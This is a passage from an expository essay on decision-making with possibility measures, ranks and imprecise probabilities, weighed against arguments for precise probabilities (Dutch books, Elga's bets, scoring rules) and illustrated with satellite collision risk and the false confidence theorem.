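| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | stay |
| 3 | 50 | 3 | 4 | stay |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | stay |

Spohn sums up the rule by saying that she should move if her confidence in getting tenure is greater than the smaller of two numbers, the value of the promotion and her confidence in getting it. This summary is right for the first three rows but wrong for the last, where the smaller number is −3 and she would have to move to a post in which she expects to fail. The full formula gives staying a value of 0, because the worst outcome of staying is keeping her present job.

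Spohn finds the advice plausible in this case but grants that it may look quite implausible in others. One reason is that drowning occurs with ranks too. If staying could bring either the promotion or something as good as tenure in the new post, and neither would surprise her at all, the formula would still give staying a value of 4, the same as if the promotion were certain. Fargier and Sabbadin's proof covers rules based on orders of magnitude as well as possibility.

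The effect is strong in Giang and Shenoy's own example, about a woman building a house in an earthquake zone. She expects an earthquake of intensity 4 on a scale from 0 to 12 and gives rising degrees of disbelief to weaker and stronger ones, up to 7 for intensity 12, which would destroy everything. The formula gives the prospect a value of −1, between the values of intensity 3 (0) and intensity 4 (−2), and Giang and Shenoy conclude that she should build to withstand intensity 4. But if her disbelief in total destruction fell from 7 to 0, making it as credible as the earthquake she expects, the value would still be −1. Her utilities treat intensity 4, at which people might lose some crockery, as nearly as bad as total destruction. On an order-of-magnitude scale, an outcome rated that close to the worst can keep the worst one from affecting the value.

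### Upper expected loss

The mechanic's grades can also stand for a set of probability distributions, and she can then use an average after all. For each distribution that her grades permit, she could work out the expected loss from restarting the pump. The largest of these is the upper expected loss. She doesn't have to search through the distributions to find it, because it equals a Choquet integral, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet:

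upper expected loss = ∫₀¹ (largest loss among states with possibility above s) ds.

As s runs from 0 to 0.1, all four faults have a possibility above s, and the largest loss is 1,000. From 0.1 to 0.3 the casing drops out and the largest loss is 50. From 0.3 to 0.6 it is 10, and above 0.6 only the worn seal remains, with a loss of 0. Multiplying each loss by the length of its stretch gives

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 113.

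The permitted distribution that reaches this figure gives the four faults probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Replacing the pump costs 100 under every distribution, so she should replace it.

This rule gives full weight to the size of the disaster. If a burst casing would cost a million instead of 1,000, the upper expected loss would rise from 113 to 100,013. The guard, which cuts the original loss of 1,000 to 100, would lower the upper expected loss from 113 to 23 and make restarting the better choice. But the mechanic has to supply real numbers, not just an ordering, for both possibilities and losses, and the possibilities must be reliable upper limits on probability.

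Martin, Prim and Williams (2026), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, recommend choosing the option with the smallest upper expected loss. They argue that nothing in the grades shows that one permitted distribution is more likely than another, so a person can be sure that her expected loss is small only by making its upper limit small. The argument is good if she has no opinion beyond the grades. But the grades also permit a distribution of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, under which restarting has an expected loss of about 6. If that distribution is closer to what she thinks, the rule makes her spend 100 to avoid that expected loss.

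The lower expected loss of restarting is 0, because the grades are consistent with the fault certainly being the seal. Some theorists therefore use an index of pessimism to weigh the upper expected loss against the lower one. With a weight of 0.8 on the upper figure, restarting scores 0.8 × 113 = 90.4, and the mechanic should restart the pump. Martin and colleagues reject this compromise because they see no justification for being less than fully pessimistic. Full pessimism suits their purpose, which is to draw conclusions from data without relying on earlier opinions, better than it suits a mechanic with years of experience.

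In many statistical problems the upper expected loss doesn't change the decision. Suppose a scientist has one measurement x, with errors equally likely in either direction, and wants to choose an estimate a. Her loss is the square of the error. A Bayesian with no prior preference among values has an expected loss of (x − a)² + v, where v is the variance of the measurement. The upper expected loss adds a term:

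(x − a)² + 2m|x − a| + v,

where m is the average size of a measurement error. Both are smallest when a = x, so both people report the measurement itself. They differ in how risky they consider any other estimate, and so in how much someone would have to pay them to use it.

Martin and colleagues think that this difference protects people from losing money. They simulated 5,000 sets of 15 trials with a true success rate of 0.6. In each case, a Bayesian and a user of their method accepted a squared-error loss in return for a payment equal to the risk each had calculated. On average, the Bayesian lost 0.0025 and the user gained 0.0069. But the user asked for more money to bear the same loss, so she was bound to do better whenever someone paid her price. The simulation shows that the Bayesian's price was slightly too low for this success rate, but not that the Bayesian would have chosen worse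 actions.

Choquet integrals also work for belief functions, and there they can explain the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. The known proportions put a weight of 1/3 on "red" and 2/3 on "black or yellow". For a prize of €1, the lowest expected winnings are then:

| Bet | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|
| red | €0.33 |
| black | €0 |
| red or yellow | €0.33 |
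| black or yellow | €0.67 |

A cautious person therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". A possibility measure can't produce both preferences, because it never gives both a statement and its opposite a lowest probability above zero. The averaging rule does produce them when combined with a richer measure.

### Plans with many steps

Spohn complains that hardly anyone has applied these theories. He found no example in the 2001 paper by Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, and only a small one in Giang and Shenoy's. He asks how a statistician, a planner or a game theorist would use them. In game theory, for instance, players sometimes choose at random with fixed probabilities, and he doesn't see what would replace those probabilities.

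His complaint was too strong about planning. Sabbadin had extended the pessimistic and optimistic rules to sequences of decisions by 1999, and Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016), in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, developed that work further. Their example is the owner of a startup who is rich but unknown. She advertises, and becomes famous (possibility 1) or stays unknown (possibility 0.5). If she is still unknown, she can invest or advertise again:

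| Second step | Possible results |
|---|---|
| invest | utility 0.3 (possibility 0.2) or 0.5 (possibility 1) |
| advertise again | utility 0.5 (possibility 0.5) or 0.7 (possibility 1) |

A planner can work backwards from the end, as with expected utility. Under the optimistic rule, investing at the second step is worth 0.5 and advertising again is worth 0.7. But at the start, the possibility that she will still be unknown at the second step is only 0.5, which caps that step's contribution at 0.5 in both cases. If she becomes famous, both plans lead to results worth 0.5. The two complete plans therefore tie at 0.5, although one is clearly better. They also tie under the pessimistic rule.

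Breaking ties among the final results isn't always enough, because a path through the tree is only as possible as its least possible step, so differences in the other steps are lost. Ben Amor and colleagues therefore keep every number along every path and compare the full lists. Both of their refined rules choose to advertise again. Applying the rules takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps.

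Planners often avoid that growth with a Markov decision process, a model in which an action's results depend only on the present state, so different paths to the same state can share one calculation. In *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes*, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2019) extend their method to such models when the number of steps is fixed, and show that the refined rules for whole plans again amount to expected utility with very large gaps between levels.

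These are general methods with algorithms, which is more than Spohn allowed, but they use possibility measures rather than ranks and don't extend to game theory. They are most useful to a planner with little data. Ben Amor and colleagues note that a planner can estimate the probabilities of an action's results by running a simulation many times, but may need experts to supply the degrees of possibility. A planner with a good, fast simulator already has the probabilities that ordinary methods require.

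## The case for precise probabilities

Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, challenged supporters of fuzzy logic and belief functions by claiming that probability can do anything the alternatives can do, and do it better. The best-known arguments for his view concern people who make several bets, or who make a plan and then learn something. Some of these arguments lose their force when a person makes only one decision.

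### Three tickets

The traveller who knows nothing about the mayoral election gives each of the three candidates a possibility of 1. Suppose she treats possibility as the fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if that candidate wins. She pays €3 for all three tickets and collects €1, so she loses €2 whoever wins. If she used necessity instead, her fair price for each ticket would be €0, so she would sell all three for nothing and have to pay out €1.

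A set of bets like this, each acceptable to her but certain to lose her money overall, is called a Dutch book. Any failure of additivity makes a Dutch book possible. Suppose A and B are mutually exclusive, and she prices them at 40 cents each but "A or B" at 60. A bookmaker can sell her the two single tickets for 80 cents and buy the joint ticket from her for 60. The payouts cancel, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. As Huber explains, a person is safe from Dutch books if and only if her betting prices obey the rules of probability.

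The theorem assumes that she will buy and sell at the same price. If she follows Giles's proposal, paying at most the necessity and asking at least the possibility, nobody can make a Dutch book against her. The same is true of the mechanic with the broken pump. Under any probability distribution that her grades permit, she never pays more than a ticket's expected value and never sells for less. Her expected gain is therefore never negative, so she can't be certain to lose. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* describes a general version of this result, which replaces the rules of probability with the rules for upper and lower probabilities.

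She can lose this protection by combining opinions carelessly. Suppose only two faults are possible. One colleague gives the seal a possibility of 1 and the valve 0.2, and another gives the seal 0.2 and the valve 1. If she takes the smaller grade for each fault, both get 0.2. She will then sell a ticket on each for 20 cents, collect 40 cents and pay out €1 whichever fault it is. *A geometric and game-theoretic study of the conjunction of possibility measures* (2014) examines when this way of combining two measures avoids a sure loss.

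Potential surprise and ranks don't specify betting prices, but someone who uses them to make choices will still accept some bets and refuse others. Suppose one of Shackle's choosers wants at least a dollar of gain for each dollar of loss, and someone offers her the three election tickets at 45 cents each. Each ticket could gain her 55 cents or lose her 45, and neither result would surprise her, so she buys all three. She pays $1.35 and collects $1. Someone who uses Giang and Shenoy's utilities for ranks can make the same mistake if she would rather take a gamble she has no opinion about than keep what she has.

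Both would refuse the three tickets as a package, because they would see that it loses 35 cents in every case. Their mistake comes from judging the tickets one at a time. Someone with a single probability distribution can judge them separately without making this mistake, because the expected value of a package is the sum of the expected values of its parts.

### Elga's two bets

A person who avoids sure losses may still pass up a sure gain. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on a statement H, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

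| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

A woman knows in advance that she will be offered bet A and then, immediately afterwards, bet B. She will learn nothing about H in between, and she cares only about money. If she gives H a probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p to her and bet B is worth 25p − 10. She accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so she always accepts at least one.

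Now suppose her probability for H is a range from 10 to 80 per cent. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If she judges each bet by its lowest value, she refuses both and gives up the sure $5 she would get from taking both. A possibility of 0.8 for H and 1 for its opposite leads to the same refusals. Shackle's theory does too, if neither H nor its opposite would surprise her and she wants two dollars of gain for each dollar of loss.

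Some theorists accept this result. Isaac Levi saw no obligation to use the same probability in both decisions. The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would refuse both sides of a bet at 1:2 odds, and replied that "cowards may be rational". Elga finds it absurd to refuse both bets when accepting both is certain to be better.

A stricter rule would prevent this by having her bet as though her probability were 45 per cent, the midpoint of her range. She would then accept both bets, but she would also have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Elga points out that evidence too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45 per cent is also too thin to justify that price.

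She could also let her first choice affect the second. On one proposal, refusing A narrows her range to between 60 and 80 per cent, so she will accept B. Elga objects that putting on a rain poncho would then make her more confident of rain, although she has learnt nothing about the weather. On another proposal, she refuses A and plans to accept B. But once she has refused A, B offers the same money as it would if A had never been offered, and Elga sees no reason for someone who cares only about money to treat it differently.

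A better reply is that she should look ahead. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because both bets together guarantee her $5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end with nothing. Her first choice is between $5 and nothing, so she should accept A even under the most cautious rule. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument does not refute this rule, and Sahlin and Weirich make the same point in *Unsharp sharpness*. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

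Some rules let her refuse both A and B even if she looks ahead. Suppose she may choose any option that is best under at least one probability in her range. After accepting A, she may refuse B, because A alone is worth $12.50 if the probability of H is 10 per cent. If she expects to refuse B whatever happens, she may also refuse A, because A alone is worth −$5 at 80 per cent. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* finds that a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle holds for at least one common rule for imprecise probabilities but fails for the most permissive ones.

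*Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows Elga's title and agrees with his conclusion. It therefore sets aside the argument that, because we are unaware of so many possible consequences, impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any action. But given Elga's own correction, his two bets don't establish that probabilities should be sharp.

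They are even less of a problem for someone who makes only one decision. If she is offered only A, she has no sure $5 to give up. If she is offered both bets together, she can see that taking both always wins $5. The problem returns when different people make the many small decisions that add up to a large one. Two departments of a firm, for example, could each refuse one of the bets without noticing that the firm had given up a sure $5.

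### Plans that change after learning

Elga adds that the worst-case rule sometimes makes a person pay to avoid relevant information. The mechanic's upper expected loss, the largest average loss her grades allow, can illustrate this.

Her grades for a worn seal, a blocked valve, a burnt-out motor and a cracked casing are still 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If she restarts the pump, the respective losses are 0, 10, 50 and now 400 thousand euros. Replacing the pump costs 100 thousand. She is about to open it and look at the seal. If the seal is worn, she will restart the pump at no loss. She plans what to do if the seal is intact.

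| Upper expected loss | Restart if intact | Replace if intact |
|---|---|---|
| Before she looks | 53 | 60 |
| After she finds the seal intact | 400 | 100 |

The first row comes from 0.1 × 400 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 53 and 0.6 × 100 = 60, so she plans to restart the pump. But once she finds the seal intact and conditions every permitted distribution on that fact, the probability of a cracked casing could be as high as 1, so she now wants to replace the pump. If she foresees this change, she will pay up to €7,000 to restart the pump without opening it to look.

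This can't happen to someone with a single probability distribution. The expected loss of her plan is

P(worn) × loss if worn + P(intact) × expected loss given intact.

Her choice of what to do if the seal is intact affects only the last factor, so the option that looks best before she opens the pump still looks best when she finds the seal intact.

The product rule for revising possibilities fixes this example, but not a variant in which a worn seal would cost her 60 whatever she did. In the original example, the rule divides the remaining grades by 0.6, which turns 53 and 60 into about 88 and 100 and leaves restarting as the better choice. In the variant, her upper expected losses before looking are 94 for restarting the pump if the seal is intact and 84 for replacing it, so she plans to replace it. After she finds the seal intact, the losses are again 88 and 100, so she restarts the pump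 instead.

Reversals don't always happen. In one example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), a person learns something irrelevant to the question she has to decide, and her best plan beforehand agrees with her best choice afterwards. Some choice rules also avoid the problem. With the pessimistic value and the minimum rule for learning, or with Giang and Shenoy's utilities for ranks, new evidence can break a tie between two plans but can't reverse a strict preference. The objection doesn't apply to Shackle's theory, but only because the theory has no settled rule for learning.

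People usually investigate before making an irreversible decision, so a rule that can lead them to pay not to investigate is a poor guide. This problem doesn't arise for someone who makes only one choice and can learn nothing beforehand, because they have no plan to reverse.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters need some way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, penalises a forecast x by (1 − x)² if the event happens and by x² if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes that rain has a probability p, her expected penalty is

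p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when x = p. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting her true belief always gives her a better expected score than any other report.

The traveller who gives all three candidates a possibility of 1 gets a total penalty of 2 on this score, because two of them will lose. Reporting their necessities, which are all 0, gives a penalty of 1. Reporting a probability of 1/3 for each gives 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, whoever wins. The philosopher James Joyce proved a general version in 1998. For certain ways of measuring accuracy, if degrees of belief break the rules of probability, some assignment of probabilities is more accurate in every possible case.

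This argument doesn't rely on bets and applies to a single forecast, but it assumes that a degree of belief should be close to 1 for a true statement and close to 0 for a false one. A possibility of 1 means only that nothing counts against a statement, so it isn't meant to meet that standard. Ranks have no upper limit, and Raidl and Spohn note that an argument like Joyce's seems at first not to apply to ranks at all.

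Lindley argued in 1982 that any measure that does well under scoring must be a transformed probability, which would exclude possibility measures. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, replied that possibility measures are limits of measures that pass Lindley's test. For example, suppose grades of 0.6 and 0.3 are combined by raising each to the power k, adding them, and taking the k-th root. The result is 0.9 for k = 1, about 0.67 for k = 2 and about 0.6001 for k = 10, so it approaches the larger grade. But at k = 10 the underlying probabilities are 0.6 per cent and 0.0006 per cent, so this defence works only by moving towards probabilities that differ by enormous factors.

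A forecaster might instead report a range, such as 20 to 80 per cent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, extended the Brier score to such forecasts. In 2012 they proved that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper forecasts is strictly proper.

For example, under the Brier score, a forecast of 50 per cent gets a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose we also give the range of 20 to 80 per cent a fixed penalty. If that penalty is above 0.25, everyone does better to report 50 per cent than the range, including a person whose honest answer is the range. If it is exactly 0.25, she has no reason to prefer the honest answer. If it is below 0.25, a person who believes the probability is exactly 50 per cent does better to report the range.

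Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude in *Scoring imprecise credences* that Joyce can't hold both that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational and that rational beliefs may be imprecise. The theorem doesn't settle which view to give up. It concerns single-number scores, but someone with imprecise beliefs has a range of expected scores for each report, so she needs a further rule for comparing those ranges.

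Her client can supply that rule. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) developed scores for imprecise forecasts in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, allow for clients who don't always guard against the worst case. In their scheme, the client tells the forecaster only how likely he is to use various rules, such as taking an average or assuming the worst. If the rule is then chosen at random in a suitable way, she does best to report her whole range honestly. This answers the charge that no score can reward honest imprecision, but only when a client is involved.

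Calibration, which compares forecasts with how often events happen, is too easy a test for forecasts given as ranges. A forecaster who gives rain a 20 to 30 per cent chance on each of 100 days passes if it rains on 20 to 30 of them. But as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes, she always passes if she says "0 to 100 per cent" every day. So good calibration doesn't show that a possibility measure is useful unless its ranges are also narrow enough to guide a decision.

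### How small risks add up

Suppose that a plant can fail in a thousand independent ways, each with a probability of 0.001 this year. The probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If each failure instead has a possibility of 0.1, the possibility of at least one failure is still 0.1. Surprise and ranks don't accumulate either, because all three measures use the same rule for "or". This objection applies to all of them, and fully so even for someone who will run the plant only once.

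The opposite problem, familiar from Shackle's chain of ten failures, arises when an accident requires ten independent events to coincide.

| Measure | One event | At least one of 1,000 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.63 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Possibility, product rule | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Possibility, minimum rule | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Potential surprise, from 0 to 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
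| Rank | 3 | 3 | 30 |

Ten independent safeguards therefore look no better than one under Shackle's rule or the minimum rule, but the additional safeguards count under the product rule and ranking functions.

These measures don't add up the risks from separate ways to fail, and this affects choices. An engineer who eliminates 999 of the thousand ways to fail cuts the probability of failure from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But if every failure would cost the same, her work doesn't change the upper expected loss, the pessimistic value, Shackle's focus loss or the value that Giang and Shenoy's formula gives. None of these rules gives the owner a reason to pay for her work. Under the same rules, a designer could also keep adding ways to fail without the plant ever looking more dangerous.

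A defender of possibility theory could reply that the grades were badly assigned. If 0.1 is an upper limit on the probability that any failure occurs, then a thousand equally likely, independent failures can each have a probability of only about one in 10,000. An engineer who judged only that each failure had a probability of at most 0.1 has made a far weaker claim, which allows the probability of at least one failure to be as high as 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically 1. She can calculate this with sets of probabilities, but she must give up the rule that makes possibility measures simple.

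The shared rule for "or" would be right if the failures always happened together. If an earthquake with a probability of 0.001 would break all thousand pipes, and nothing else could break them, the chance that at least one breaks would also be 0.001. If each pipe still had a 0.001 chance of breaking but no two could break together, that chance would be 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. So someone who uses probabilities also has to know how the failures are related, and assuming independence can be badly wrong. If a flood with a probability of one in 10,000 would disable all ten safeguards, the chance that they all fail is at least one in 10,000, not the 10⁻³⁰ calculated by assuming independence.

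## Tests against probability in satellites, engineering and neural networks

Additivity protects a bettor from certain loss, but it also means that any probability she withholds from one statement goes to its opposite. This causes trouble for satellite operators, who must decide whether to move a satellite when it seems likely to pass close to another object. Moving it uses fuel, but a collision would destroy it and scatter debris, and enough debris could make low orbits unusable. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) argues that the usual probability of collision makes operators far too confident that their satellites are safe.

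### Why worse data lower the probability of a collision

Analysts picture the encounter on a flat plane at right angles to the objects' relative motion. One object sits at the centre. The other hits it if it crosses the plane within a distance R, the combined radius of the two. Tracking data give an estimated crossing point at a distance D from the centre, with a random error. In the simplest case, the error has the same standard deviation S in every direction. The analysts then treat the true crossing point as normally distributed around the estimate, and the probability of collision is the share of this distribution that falls inside the circle of radius R. When S is several times R,

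P(collision) ≈ R²/(2S²) × e^(−D²/2S²).

Suppose that R is 10 metres and the estimated miss distance D is 50 metres.

| Uncertainty S | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.2% |
| 35 m | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.12% |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% |

As S rises from 16 to 35 metres, more of the distribution reaches the circle. Beyond 35 metres, the distribution mostly gets thinner, because the same total probability covers a larger area while the circle stays the same size. With an uncertainty of 1,600 metres, the analyst knows almost nothing about where the object will cross and calculates a risk of about 1 in 50,000. Aerospace researchers call this fall in calculated risk "probability dilution".

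The arithmetic would make sense if the orbit varied at random. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are otherwise certain to collide, one of which has a badly controlled thruster that can push it only in a random direction. A bigger random push makes a collision less likely, but recalculating the orbits from worse data doesn't, because it doesn't move either satellite.

Even a direct hit looks unlikely when the data are poor. The probability is highest when D is zero, where it equals 1 − e^(−R²/2S²). If S is ten times R, this is 0.5 per cent, so the analyst is always at least 99.5 per cent confident of safety, even if the satellites are about to collide. Balch and colleagues report that ratios of S to R above ten are normal, since the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres a week ahead.

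Operators know that the probabilities are small, and some set their alarms accordingly. A NASA group at the Goddard Space Flight Center treats any encounter with a probability above 0.00044 as high risk. To find out how well this works, suppose that two objects really are heading for the centres of each other. The estimated distance D then comes entirely from tracking error, and e^(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The alarm goes off when R²/(2S²) times this number exceeds 0.00044, so

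share of head-on collisions detected ≈ 1 − 0.00088 × (S/R)².

Balch and colleagues calculated a detection rate of 91.2 per cent when S/R is 10 and 64.8 per cent when it is 20. When S/R is above 33.74, the alarm can't detect a collision. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the uncertainty must therefore fall below about 170 metres before the alarm can detect a collision.

An operator could set a different threshold for each encounter to catch a fixed share of collisions. Balch and colleagues accept this in principle, but she would then be using the computed figure as a test score rather than as the probability of a collision.

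### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever someone uses data to form a probability distribution for an unknown continuous quantity. They assume that the distribution has a density (a curve whose area over a range gives the probability of that range) with a finite peak. They show that for any level of belief and any frequency, both below 100 per cent, some false statement about the quantity will get at least that much belief at least that often.

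Bathroom scales can illustrate the proof. A man weighs exactly 70 kilograms, and the scales have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. A woman who reads them has no earlier opinion about his weight, so her probability distribution for it is a normal curve centred on the reading. We want to find a false statement that she will believe to degree 0.95.

1. Find a height that the peak of her density stays below as often as required. Here the peak is always about 0.4 per kilogram.
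2. Divide 0.05 by that height, which gives about 0.12 kilograms, and mark a range of this width around the true weight, from 69.94 to 70.06.
3. The probability of the range is at most its width times the height of the peak, so it can't exceed 0.05.
4. By additivity, the statement "his weight is outside this range" has a probability of at least 0.95. The statement is false, and she believes it to this degree every time she uses the scales.

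More data would raise the peak and narrow the range, but there would always be such a range. For satellites, the collision circle corresponds to the range.

### Validity and inferential models

A method is valid if, for every false statement and every α, it gives the statement a belief of 1 − α or more with a frequency of at most α. For example, a valid method gives any false statement a belief of 95 per cent or more at most 5 per cent of the time. Giving up additivity isn't enough to make a method valid, since a measure could depart from additivity by a tiny amount and mislead people almost as badly as an additive one. A method can also be valid but useless if it never assigns any belief to any statement.

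Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, reviews a method that is valid but still learns from data. An inferential model is a rule that turns data into degrees of belief. Martin's version first ranks the candidate values by their relative likelihood, meaning each value's likelihood divided by the largest. It then gives each value θ the possibility

π(θ) = the probability, if θ is true, of data that fit θ no better than the actual data.

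This is a p-value. If the scales show 71 kilograms, a weight of 71 has a possibility of 1. A weight of 70 has a possibility of 0.32, because the scales are wrong by a kilogram or more 32 per cent of the time, and a weight of 69 has a possibility of about 0.05. The possibility of a range is the largest possibility of any weight in it, so the range from 69.94 to 70.06 has a possibility of about 0.35. The false statement that the man's weight is outside this range therefore has a necessity of 1 − 0.35, or 0.65. The necessity of that false statement reaches 0.95 only when the reading is more than about two kilograms out, which happens about 4 per cent of the time.

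The general proof starts from the construction, which gives the true value a possibility of 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time. Any true statement includes the true value, so its possibility is at least as high. Its negation, which is false, therefore gets a necessity of 0.95 or more at most 5 per cent of the time. This bound holds for all false statements at once, including any chosen after seeing the data.

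The proof relies on the rule for "or", the same rule that hides how small risks accumulate. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* that this rule stops people from mistaking compatibility with the data for support. "The satellites will miss" is true at a huge number of crossing points. When the data are poor, each of these points is merely compatible with them, but the points' probabilities add up to 99.5 per cent or more. Possibilities are not summed, so the statement gets a positive necessity only if the data count against every point inside the collision circle.

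For the encounter with a 10-metre circle and an estimated miss of 50 metres, Martin's formula gives these results:

| Uncertainty S | Possibility of collision | Necessity of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 35 m | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 200 m | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1,600 m | almost 1 | almost 0 |

Worse data now make the analyst less confident of safety at every step. But they don't make her believe that a collision will happen, because the necessity of a collision is zero in every row.

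Operators already have a tool with this property: the ellipsoid they draw around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position at a chosen level of confidence. Ellipsoids for higher levels contain those for lower ones, so together they form a possibility measure. Balch and colleagues recommend considering a manoeuvre whenever the two objects' ellipsoids overlap or are closer than the combined radius R.

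If the objects are going to collide and both ellipsoids contain the true positions, the ellipsoids must be at least that close, so the operator gets a warning. She can fail to detect the collision only if at least one ellipsoid doesn't contain its object. This happens about 0.11 per cent of the time for an ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations. If she always moves the satellite after a warning, her chance of failing to detect a collision is therefore at most 0.227 per cent, even if the errors for the two objects are related. The quality of the data doesn't affect this limit. But Balch and colleagues assume normally distributed errors with no bias, which may not hold for forecasts made too far ahead or from too few observations.

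### What the guarantee means for decisions

Martin and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the smallest upper expected loss. They have proved that validity gives some protection in decisions too. In at least 90 per cent of cases, every available action has an upper expected loss of at least a tenth of the loss it would really cause. More generally, for any α between 0 and 1, every action's upper expected loss is at least α times the loss it would cause, with a frequency of at least 1 − α.

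An action's upper expected loss is at least the possibility of the true state multiplied by the loss in that state. So if the upper expected loss is below a tenth of the loss in the true state, the possibility of that state must be below a tenth, and validity makes that rare.

This prevents gross underestimates of the loss, but it doesn't show that the chosen action will be good. A method that assigned an enormous upper loss to every action would pass the same test. Martin and colleagues partly address this by proving that, under certain conditions, the upper expected loss approaches the true loss as data accumulate. They also simulated estimating how much results varied between groups. Their estimates and a Bayesian's had equivalent average losses, so the extra caution in assessing risk didn't improve the estimates.

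### Which false statements matter

Nobody needs to know whether a man's weight falls outside a particular 120-gram range. A Bayesian can therefore accept the theorem but reply that the false statements it produces are of no interest.

Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, agrees that some examples are trivial but gives one that looks more serious. It concerns the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Martin simulated 1,000 samples of ten observations each, with a true mean of 0.1 and a true standard deviation of 1, so the true coefficient was 10. A Bayesian analysis, using an existing prior designed for this coefficient, often gave a probability close to 1 to the false statement that the coefficient was at most 9. Martin later found the same problem with a straight line fitted to 25 points. The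 true line crossed zero at −3, but the analysis often gave a high probability to a crossing point greater than −1.

Both examples pose questions that are hard to answer from the data. Ten observations with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 can't even establish that the true mean is positive, let alone distinguish a coefficient of 9 from one of 10. The Bayesian's mistake is to sound certain when she has learnt so little. Martin acknowledges that the problem is notoriously hard, and conjectures that false confidence mostly affects non-linear functions of the unknown quantities, such as ratios and distances. If that is right, a Bayesian can test her method on simulated data with known answers before she trusts her probability for a statement about such a function.

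The reply fails for satellites, because whether the other object will cross the small circle is exactly what the operator wants to know.

### Base rates and fuel

The detection rates for NASA's alarm measure how often it goes off when there is a real collision. An operator with an estimate for a particular encounter wants to know how often encounters like it end in a collision, which depends on how common collisions are.

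Suppose that objects on unrelated orbits cross a square two kilometres wide at evenly spread points. A circle with a radius of 10 metres covers about one part in 12,700 of the square. Someone with no tracking data should therefore give a collision a probability of 1 in 12,700, and over many encounters she would be right. But her lack of data doesn't make the satellites on a collision course any safer, and she can't tell which ones they are.

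Martin accepts that false confidence is not a concern when there is genuine prior information, although the results are then only as good as that information. The usual calculation assumes that every crossing point was equally likely before the tracking data arrived. This may be nearly true for unrelated orbits and distances of a few hundred metres, and records of past encounters could be used to test it. If it is true, the diluted probabilities are correct on average, and even when an alarm misses most collisions, the encounters it fails to flag may each have only a tiny risk.

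Whether to accept that risk depends on how burdensome a manoeuvre is. With an uncertainty of 200 metres and evenly spread crossing points, a rule that uses Martin's possibilities and limits missed collisions to 0.227 per cent would move the satellite whenever the estimated miss distance is below about 710 metres. This means about 5,000 manoeuvres for every collision that would otherwise happen. Under NASA's threshold, the satellite would move only when the distance is below about 290 metres, which means about 840 manoeuvres per such collision and a detection rate of around 65 per cent.

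At an estimated distance of 700 metres, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 370,000. An operator who moves the satellite at that distance acts as though a collision were at least 370,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre. The damage that debris does to everyone else might justify this, but validity can't show whether it does, because it limits one kind of error without weighing it against the other. Expected utility weighs the two directly.

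The cautious rule has a further difficulty when the data are very poor. If the uncertainty is 1,600 metres, moving the satellite by 100 metres hardly changes the chance of a collision. The operator would have to move it several kilometres to satisfy the rule.

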